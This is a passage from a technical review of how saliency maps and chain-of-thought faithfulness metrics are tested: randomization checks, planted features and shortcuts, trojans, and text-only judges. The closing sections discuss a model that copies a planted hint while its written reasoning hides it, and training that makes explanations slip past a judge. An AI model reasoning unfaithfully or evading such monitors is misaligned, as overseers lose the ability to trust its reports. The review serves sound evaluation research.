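2. Randomizing the weights or the training labels destroys what the model learned.
3. A method whose map stays the same therefore doesn't depend on what the model learned, and is unsuitable for these purposes.

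The conclusion applies only to these purposes. A map that reflects only the architecture could still help someone studying the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step toward better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

As with metrics, passing proves much less than failing. Even a map of fresh random noise passes, because it changes every time. A reviewer of the paper wrote that the tests could identify bad explanations but could not really identify good ones, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, likewise treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient.

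A small change can also make a failing method pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a gradient × input map for every class. They then set a pixel's score for the chosen class to zero if another class gives that pixel a more extreme score in the same direction. In a random network, each class is about equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so with a thousand classes the map goes almost blank. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much higher total score than the others and keeps enough pixels for a recognizable map.

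The idea behind this is reasonable, because a pixel that supports another class even more strongly is poor evidence for the chosen one. But the method would pass whether or not the network relied on the pixels that remain. Gupta and Arora suspected that the same change would let many other methods pass.

### How to measure the change

The argument also depends on measuring the change correctly, and researchers disagreed from the beginning about how to do that. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks gave visually and quantitatively similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for Integrated Gradients, this result came from the analysis.

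Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high absolute rank correlation even if all their other scores are random. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized, roughly the same as when they multiplied one digit by two sets of random numbers. When they instead kept all the pixels and the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

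The full paper also reported signed correlations in response, and the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Integrated Gradients does depend on the network's weights, but a display without signs hides most of that dependence. Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that the method was trustworthy, and they agreed that the displays needed more work, since people look at the pictures, not the numbers.

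SSIM has a different problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined one of the factors in its formula:

(2σ*ᴀʙ* + *C*) / (σ*ᴀ*² + σ*ʙ*² + *C*)

The variances σ*ᴀ*² and σ*ʙ*² measure how much the scores vary within a patch of each map, the covariance σ*ᴀʙ* measures how much the two maps' scores vary together, and *C* is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. Low SSIM counts as success in the randomization test, so meaningless maps get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so gradient maps may do well partly for the same reason. A method with a lower SSIM doesn't necessarily depend more on the model.

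Other measures, such as cosine similarity, can make a large change look small. The maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found this pattern in the explanations built into an image classifier. The maps from before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The method therefore fails the randomization test under cosine similarity but passes under either of the other two measures.

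### What survives randomization

Randomizing a model from the top down at first leaves some of what it learned intact. Binder and colleagues split the network into lower layers φ, which keep their trained weights, and upper layers *g*, which are random, so the output is *g*(φ(*x*)). If φ filters out the surface of a lake, *g* gets no information about it, and the lake can't affect the output whatever weights *g* has. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they randomized the layers above layer 12 of VGG-16, an image classifier. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score back through the network. The ball and flagstick on a golf course stayed prominent, and the grass and water stayed irrelevant.

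Strong features also tend to remain influential after randomization. Suppose a layer has two groups of active units, equal in size, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. The next layer multiplies them all by random weights. Binder and colleagues calculate that if the strong group's weighted total is positive, the weak group's will exceed it at most about 3% of the time. The output changes, but it still depends mostly on the same parts of the image.

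Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more. Their skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so randomizing that layer leaves one route intact. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after this kind of randomization were clearly correlated. Binder and colleagues conclude that a faithful map has to keep some of its structure after randomization, and that a method can get beyond a certain score on the test only by becoming less faithful.

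This weakens the case against methods whose maps change only a little, but not the case against methods whose maps ignore the class entirely. Sixt and colleagues found such maps without randomizing anything. They took one image and used a common version of LRP to explain the network's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two maps were almost identical. Across 200 images, methods of this kind gave nearly the same map for the correct class and a random class, with SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs must use some different evidence for each, and these maps don't show it.

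Sixt and colleagues also proved why this version of LRP fails. It passes only positive contributions back through the layers, so it multiplies the class score by a long chain of matrices with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of these matrices approaches a matrix that sends every vector in the same direction. The vector that reaches the pixels then points the same way whatever happens in the last layer, and only its length can change. The final map is usually rescaled, which removes that difference too. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, was the only method in this family that passed.

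Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain the failures differently. They argue that these methods partly reconstruct the input. The random weight vectors in a layer point in all directions, but only those on the same side as the input produce a response. If a method also drops the negative terms, the remaining vectors add up to something close to the input. Randomizing the upper layers doesn't disturb this, so the map hardly changes.

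Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content. A map that fails a randomization test may therefore still respond to other changes to the weights. Zheng and colleagues also disagree with Binder and colleagues about the strong features. When they started from the upper layers, the weakest active units gave essentially the same maps as the strongest ones.

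The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the randomization results. But blurred patches make unusual images, so the fall in score may partly reflect the patches themselves. In a picture with one object, a map that traces the object's outline could also do well without depending on the class. Sixt and colleagues mention another removal test, which retrains the network after deleting the pixels. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly on it, both worse than a random baseline. The results of the removal tests therefore differ too much to settle which methods to reject.

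Some researchers now report that their method failed a randomization test without treating the failure as decisive. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested its own method, SplitLRP, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16, and the maps barely changed (rank correlation of about 1.00). The paper cites the known shortcomings of top-down randomization and uses the test only as a supplementary check.

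### Whether the task allows a difference

A map can also stay the same because the image contains only one thing to highlight. An MNIST image has a digit on a black background, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a similar problem may arise with ImageNet, where photographs often have a single centered object.

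The paper describes this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so the effect of the network on the map is mixed up with the effect of the task. To separate them, it compares the networks task by task and averages the differences:

Λ(*x*) = Σ*ₜ* [*S*(*x*; *Mₜ*) − *S*(*x*; *M′*)] · Pr(*T* = *t* | *X* = *x*)

Here *S*(*x*; *Mₜ*) is the map of image *x* for a network trained on task *t*, *S*(*x*; *M′*) is the map for a random network, and Pr is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the special case in which every task is natural. According to the paper, this restriction is unnecessary because the question is whether the method's maps can depend on the model at all.

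It therefore built tasks in which a trained network should need different parts of the image than a random network would respond to. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and separate networks learned to name the digit and the added shape. A third task paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the same group. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient gave maps that differed clearly from those for a random network. In the digit-and-shape and paired-photograph tasks, the maps also highlighted the object that determined the label.

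These are strong counterexamples to the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. The evidence is a set of example maps, but the task design allows them to be compared with a known answer, as planted features do. However, the paper compared trained networks only with completely random ones. A method that depends only on the lower layers could pass this comparison and still ignore the last layer, as Sixt and colleagues found. A user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another would still have reason to avoid Guided Backpropagation.

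The data test has a related weakness. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noted that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. A correct map could therefore look similar whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels. The reviewer still hoped to see some difference, as most people would, but nobody knows how large it should be.

### Repairing the tests

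In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix several of these problems. They first compared top-down randomization with bottom-up randomization, which starts at the layer nearest the pixels. In either order, randomizing just one layer reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers to about 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes, but the maps changed much more in the bottom-up order. Even Guided Backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, changed noticeably. This supports Binder and colleagues' point that the lower layers preserve much of a map after the model can no longer classify.

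Their "smooth" version of the test reduces noise in the maps. It adds small random changes to the image, makes a map for each of 50 noisy copies, and averages the maps before comparing them. The gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of that gap.

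The "efficient" version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how complex each map is and calculates

(complexity after randomization − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they spread evenly over many values and low when most are the same. If randomization raises the entropy from 2 to 3, for example, the result is 0.5. This version relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map, which isn't always reasonable. Gupta and Arora's method gives an almost blank map for a random network, which is sensible when the network has learned nothing. A blank map has almost no entropy, so the method would do badly on this version despite passing the original.

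The efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), contrary to the original findings. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control. These generally ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, so the ranking isn't a safe basis for choosing between these methods.

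They then checked the tests' reliability using the framework from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the images or weights and different results after large ones. One of the repaired versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of task and methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lead over the original test ranged from 0.140 (0.740 against 0.600) to a negligible 0.001 (0.651 against 0.650). This is evidence that the repaired tests are more consistent, but a consistent test can still measure the wrong thing.

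Binder and colleagues recommend using the original test only to decide whether randomization has any effect on a map, not to compare methods that pass. By that standard, every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including Guided Backpropagation, so the test gives no grounds for rejecting any of them. A stricter test would need a threshold for how much a map must change, and the right threshold depends on the layers, the architecture and the image. This fits the concern in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a carefully performed check may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

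### Images and text

Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied cascading randomization to an Inception image classifier and to BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. They used Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input.

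For images, maps that included the multiplication kept the structure of the image through the randomization, while maps without it looked random from the third layer on and had an SSIM about half as high. In the data test on MNIST, the digit likewise remained visible after training on shuffled labels only when the map included the multiplication. For text, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random, and the typical cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

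Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how a text classifier represents words. BERT turns each token into a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores each number. They add up these scores to get one per token, and many positive and negative scores cancel out. The lists also lack the visible structure of an image, so multiplying the gradients by them doesn't leave a recognizable copy of the input in the explanation.

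The main results for images and text are hard to compare directly because they use SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues used rank correlation for both, it was typically near zero after randomization, with more variation for text. Image explanations therefore seem less sensitive to randomization mainly when the measure detects visual structure, as SSIM does. Still, the same method's explanations can look nearly unchanged for an image and completely different for a sentence, so a failure in one domain doesn't establish a failure in the other. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare explanations with and without multiplication by the input to see how much comes from the input alone.

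## Tests on image and text classifiers with planted features

A tester needs to know which features a model relies on to check whether a saliency map highlights the right ones, and not only whether the map depends on the model. The tester can, for example, plant a feature in the training data, such as a watermark on every image of one class, and train a model that uses it. A good saliency map for this model should highlight the watermark. The test's reliability depends on the evidence that the model uses the planted feature, and early versions of the test left some doubt about whether it did.

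### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of scenes. They used ten kinds of object (such as dogs and backpacks) and ten kinds of scene (such as bedrooms and bamboo forests), with 1,000 images for each combination. On these images they trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object tells the scene network nothing about its label. To check what each network needed, Yang and Kim removed parts of the images:

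| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a gray background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Chance is 10%, so each network fails without its own part of the image and does fine without the other part. A good saliency method should therefore give a pasted dog much more weight for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim used the difference as their main score. (If they had scored only the scene network's maps, a method that gave every pixel a zero would have done perfectly.)

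GradCAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed between networks, which is consistent with the randomization results. The plain gradient also scored low, but it was one of the two best methods at giving a pasted object less weight than the scenery it covered. Which method looks best therefore depends on the score used.

They also trained ten scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The weight GradCAM gave to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy, while the other saliency methods changed much less. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar series, with a colored block in anywhere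 from none to all of each class's training images.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a misleading background. They put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the network they trained on these images correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the saliency maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gives all the weight to the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two.

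All 15 methods scored much higher, between 0.78 and 0.98, against a second standard that multiplied the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. This comparison is partly circular because the standard includes the method's own output. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, rose from 0.075 to 0.98.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) pointed out a more basic problem. The 97% accuracy on backgrounds shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animals. The model they trained on the same dataset did well on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together, so a map that highlights the dog might be correct. They also doubted Yang and Kim's check, because a network may fail on a gray background just because it has never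 seen one.

### Proving that the model uses the cue

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the labels random, so that nothing in the original image can predict them. Suppose a tester labels each bird photograph 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, then adds a small colored dot to it. In 95% of the images the dot matches the label (red for 1, blue for 0), and in the other 5% it has the wrong color. The dot's color depends only on the label and chance, so it has no connection to the bird.

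The dot is the only part of the image that carries information about the label, so a model that ignores it will be right about half the time on new images, however good it is at recognizing birds. Always following the dot would make the model right 95% of the time. If a model gets 80%, the extra 30 points must come from the dot.

The accuracy also shows how often the model's answer agrees with the dot. Call this share *q*. The model is right 95% of the time when it agrees with the dot and 5% of the time when it doesn't, so

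accuracy = 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q*

An accuracy of 80% gives *q* = 0.83, and an accuracy of 50% gives *q* = 0.5, the value you'd expect if the model ignores the dot.

The argument requires new images, because a network can memorize random labels for its training images. It also requires enough of them. A model that ignores the dot will get at least 60 out of 100 right about 3% of the time, but at least 600 out of 1,000 less than once in a billion tries. In general, if *p*\* is the best accuracy possible without the cue, the chance of reaching an accuracy of *p* or more on *N* images without using it is at most

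Σ Binom(*n*; *N*, *p*\*), summed from *n* = ⌊*pN*⌋ to *N*

The labels don't have to be completely random. If the tester keeps each original label with probability *r* and flips it otherwise, *p*\* is the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.7, 80% accuracy on a large test set proves that the model uses the cue, but 65% doesn't.

### What the accuracy leaves open

High accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the cue. If only one class has a watermark, for example, a model may recognize the other class by the watermark's absence. The correct saliency map of an unmarked image then highlights the empty spot where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place the cue could occupy as part of the right answer.

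The same thing happens in graph networks, which classify structures of linked points such as molecules. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a case in which the tester planted a pattern for each class. The network's built-in bias terms were enough for it to identify one class without the planted pattern, so it never used that pattern and no explanation method could have found it.

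The model may also use other features. In the dot example, a model with 80% accuracy goes against the dot in 17% of the images, so something else in those images must be affecting its answer. A faithful map should show this influence even though it doesn't improve the model's accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy follows the dot every time, so other features can change only its confidence.

A feature with no connection to the label can even improve accuracy by helping the model identify the cue. Suppose some of the photographs have an orange tint that makes blue dots look reddish. A model can estimate the tint from the rest of the image and correct for it. The tint is then a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label on its own but useful in combination with another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built data with such variables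 and found that various explanation methods assigned importance to them.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) considers it a problem because experts can't easily use such an explanation to check a model against what they know about the subject. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the right answer as whatever influences the model's prediction. By that definition, which is also the one that matters for faithfulness, a map should include the tint.

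### Results with random labels

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. For each network, they altered the images of one class by blurring the edges, dimming the center, shifting the colors in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Since the labels were random, only the alteration could predict them, so nearly all the weight in these networks' saliency maps should have fallen on the altered region.

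None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, put an average of 69% of the weight on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. The methods often found a watermark more easily when its presence was the clue than when its absence was. The standard may be a little too strict for some of the alterations, since a network can tell that the center is dim only by comparing it with its surroundings, but this is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

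They also worked out how much weight the cue should get when the labels are only partly random. For a network with nearly perfect accuracy and *r* = 0.7, adding the cue alone raises accuracy by 50 points, from 50% to 100%. Adding it to the bird's own features, which allow at most 70% accuracy, gains at least 30 points. The Shapley value is the average of these two gains, at least 40 points out of a total gain of 50, so the cue should get at least 80% of the weight. This minimum falls as *r* rises, so the weight on the cue can fall too. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but it showed a clear decline only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

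For text, the researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier got over 97% right, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, which sets how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the review. This was only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

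Rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify the review from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. The models then often selected some of the random articles and missed useful ones, which would mislead a reader about which words mattered.

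### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Random labels make for a strange task, because there is nothing to learn except the cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real task and added a shortcut to it. They took three datasets of movie reviews and online comments and made each one 20% larger by adding copies of real texts with made-up tokens inserted. In these copies, the tokens alone determined the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

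- A single token gives the label (#0 or #1).
- The same token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- Both #0 and #1 are present, and their order gives the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not reveal the label.

To check that the models used the shortcuts, the researchers made a test set in which every text had one. Models trained with the shortcuts got at least 99.7% of these texts right. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the texts gave the labels away. Training with the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models could still do the real task.

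Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of shortcut tokens among a method's top-ranked tokens (the top one or two, depending on the shortcut). They used two kinds of classifier, BERT and the older LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
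| Gradient, using the length of each token's gradient vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, using the average of the vector's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, which hides random words and fits a linear model to the effects | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients, but one averages each vector's entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel out. This difference alone turns the best method for BERT into one of the worst. The choice of shortcut also matters. Gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time for the LSTM, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 when the shortcut needed two tokens. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the differences described here are large.

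### Rules that combine features

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, looked more closely at how a model uses its features. Their images are black squares that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations, counting those with no letter. They trained networks on seven different labeling rules. In a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. In a complex rule, the label depends on whether the small box is present if the large box is there, and on the letter otherwise.

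Each network was nearly perfectly accurate on new images of every combination that its rule covers. If a network gives different answers to two combinations that differ only in the small box, the box caused the difference. These comparisons show which rule the network follows, which a single overall accuracy can't do. The method requires full control over the images, so it would be hard to apply to photographs.

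A saliency method succeeded on a combination if it put more than half of its total weight on the objects that mattered. With the simple rules, most methods managed this on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation didn't. With the complex rules, only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination for any rule, and it did so only when the rule was that both boxes had to be present. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was, so a user couldn't have told the rules apart. Results got worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

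The threshold penalizes faint noise heavily, since the small box covers only 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels. That may explain some of the plain gradient's poor results, but it doesn't explain why methods gave more weight to the wrong objects under the complex rules. The plain gradient passes the randomization test but was among the weakest methods here.

### Requirements for a sound planted test

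Four requirements follow from these experiments. They apply equally to planted hints in prompts and to language models trained to have a known fault.

1. **Verify that the model uses the feature, without relying on the method under test.** Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), models learned only four of five planted correlations as shortcuts. A method that reported nothing for the fifth would have been right.
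2. **Include controls that don't use the feature.** A method that highlights every watermark will do perfectly on a model that relies on watermarks. To catch this, the tester has to run it on a model that ignores them, using images that contain them. A useless feature in the same image is another possible control. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) placed a digit next to an uninformative patch and found that gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both.
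3. **Check that a trivial method fails.** *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that picking points or links at random can recover the planted answer in some benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a method has found out anything about the model.
4. **Test the method when its user doesn't know about the feature.** In practice, people turn to explanations to find problems that they haven't thought of. Someone who already suspects the watermark can simply remove it and see whether the answer changes.

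### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their experiment around the fourth requirement. For one task, estimating children's ages from hand X-rays, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one age group. To check whether a model relied on the feature, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class paired with that feature. A model counted as reliant if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature and class.

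They then compared maps using SSIM. These are the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant model's map of an untagged image, against the normal model's map | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

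The second row shows that the maps highlight the tag even when the model ignores it, which weakens the encouraging results in the first row, especially those for Guided Backpropagation. In a similar test on dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A tester who left out the normal model would have missed this. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the tester knew what to look for.

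The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this user. But by their own rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two models did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted feature, but in a form that people usually can't see. The user also has no normal model to compare theirs with.

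Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a model that relied on a planted feature, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. Among those who also saw an explanation but had no warning about such features, the median was 3, whether the explanation was a SmoothGrad map, a list of influential training images, or scores from TCAV for concepts that the user names in advance. With a warning, the median was 2 for TCAV and still 3 for the other two, so only the group with both TCAV and a warning rejected the model.

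The earlier birds-and-dogs paper found a similar result with 54 people. Most of them noticed that the maps for a model trained on images with planted backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers that change a model's answer) and judged tools by whether they helped people work out what the triggers were. A saliency map can highlight a trigger only in an image that contains it, and a user who doesn't know about the trigger may have no such image. Casper and colleagues therefore tested seven feature-synthesis methods as well as 16 saliency methods. Feature synthesis generates new inputs from the model itself, so it could in principle reveal a trigger that appears nowhere in the user's data.

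## What a randomization test would show about a reasoning metric

One way to test a CoT metric is to change the model or the CoT, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Few of these tests have close published equivalents, so most of the expected scores below are inferred from how the metrics work, not measured in experiments. The probabilities in the examples are invented.

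| Change | Score a valid metric should return | What a pass would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, same CoT | The score for a completely unfaithful CoT, because a random model doesn't carry out the steps in the text | The score depends on the model in some way |
| Some layers random, same CoT | No fixed value, but it should fall if the model stops using the steps | The score depends on those layers |
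| Another trained model, same CoT | A lower score, unless the second model reasons in the same way | The score responds to differences between working models |
| Same model, CoT from another question | The score for a completely unfaithful CoT | The score depends on whether the CoT fits the question |

### Random weights and the same text

In the multiple-choice triangle problem, replacing the trained model's CoT with dots lowered the probability of 30 cm by 0.55. If a random model gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3 regardless of the input, the same replacement produces a drop of 0, and the filler-token metric passes the randomization test.

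Most corruption metrics will pass in the same way, because they use the model's own probabilities. *LIFT* (2025), for example, scores a reasoning step by how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a tester alters that step. The log-probabilities before and after the alteration both come from the model, so randomizing the model's weights will almost always change the score. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence.

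Binary scores are less safe because a random model may strongly prefer an arbitrary option, then switch when the text changes. If its choices before and after the change were independent and all three options equally likely, its answer would change two times out of three, and the metric would score 67% of the CoTs as faithful. The continuous score has a similar problem if the tester measures the drop in probability for the random model's own favorite option, because a favorite tends to lose probability after any change. Measuring the drop for the trained model's answer avoids this.

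The paraphrasing test has the opposite weakness. It gives a high score when the answer stays the same, so a random model that assigns each option a probability of 1/3 gets a perfect score of 1. This is an extreme version of what Parcalabescu and Frank found with GPT-2.

It therefore isn't enough for the score to change. It has to fall to the level of an unfaithful CoT, and do so for many random models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for this. (The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The tester computes the score for the trained model and for *B* random ones, then calculates

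*p* = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper recommends such tests throughout interpretability research but calls them a low bar.

### Text-only judges and edge detectors

A text-only judge fails this test because its score stays the same however the weights change. The edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps has the same limitation, since it uses only the image, not the classifier.

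Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem adds that a professor believes the answer is 30 cm. Two models write the same CoT, which finds the third side (13 cm), adds up the sides and doesn't mention the professor. One model gets its answer from these steps, and the other copies the professor's answer. A tester then changes 13 cm to 15 cm in the CoT, which makes the sum 32 cm.

| Metric | Model that uses its steps | Model that copies the hint | Random model |
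|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes (drop for 30 cm) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Text-only judge | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The judge must be wrong about at least one of the first two models. Over many such pairs, its diagnosticity would be 0.5 (counting ties as half), however intelligent the judge is. The adding-mistakes metric separates the two models easily. Replacing the steps with dots might not have separated them, because the first model could also fall back on the professor without its steps and give the same answer as before.

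Parcalabescu and Frank would object that even adding mistakes only compares outputs with other outputs, without examining the weights and circuits behind them. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input. This seems right for the example, where changing one number exposes a real difference between the models.

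The tester has to find a change that the models react to differently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) quotes an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind faithfulness tests: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If two models reacted identically to every prompt and altered CoT, no behavioral metric could distinguish them, even if they worked differently inside. The paper also points out that a language model can answer the same prompt differently across runs, so a difference between two single runs may be noise.

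Some judge prompts allow for uncertainty. The one in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) has an "uncertain" label for steps whose faithfulness "cannot be determined from the observable text alone". That is the right label for every step from the two models above, but the prompt also requires an overall verdict of yes or no.

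### When a judge is still useful

Different processes may rarely produce identical texts. If text and process are usually correlated, a judge can still be informative without access to the model, just as an edge detector often finds the object that a classifier uses. Adebayo and colleagues' rule also rejects a method only when the method ignores something that matters for the task, and choosing which CoTs deserve a closer look is less demanding than establishing how a model reached its answer.

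Suppose 20 of 100 CoTs are unfaithful, and a judge flags 15 of these along with 8 of the 80 faithful ones. About 65% of the flagged CoTs are unfaithful, so the judge is clearly useful. Then the developer trains the model to write smoother explanations. There are still 20 unfaithful CoTs, but the judge now flags only 3 of them, along with 2 faithful ones. The drop from 23 flags to 5 looks like a great improvement, even though the number of unfaithful CoTs hasn't changed. A judge's accuracy on one model is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the next, especially if training has changed how the model writes.

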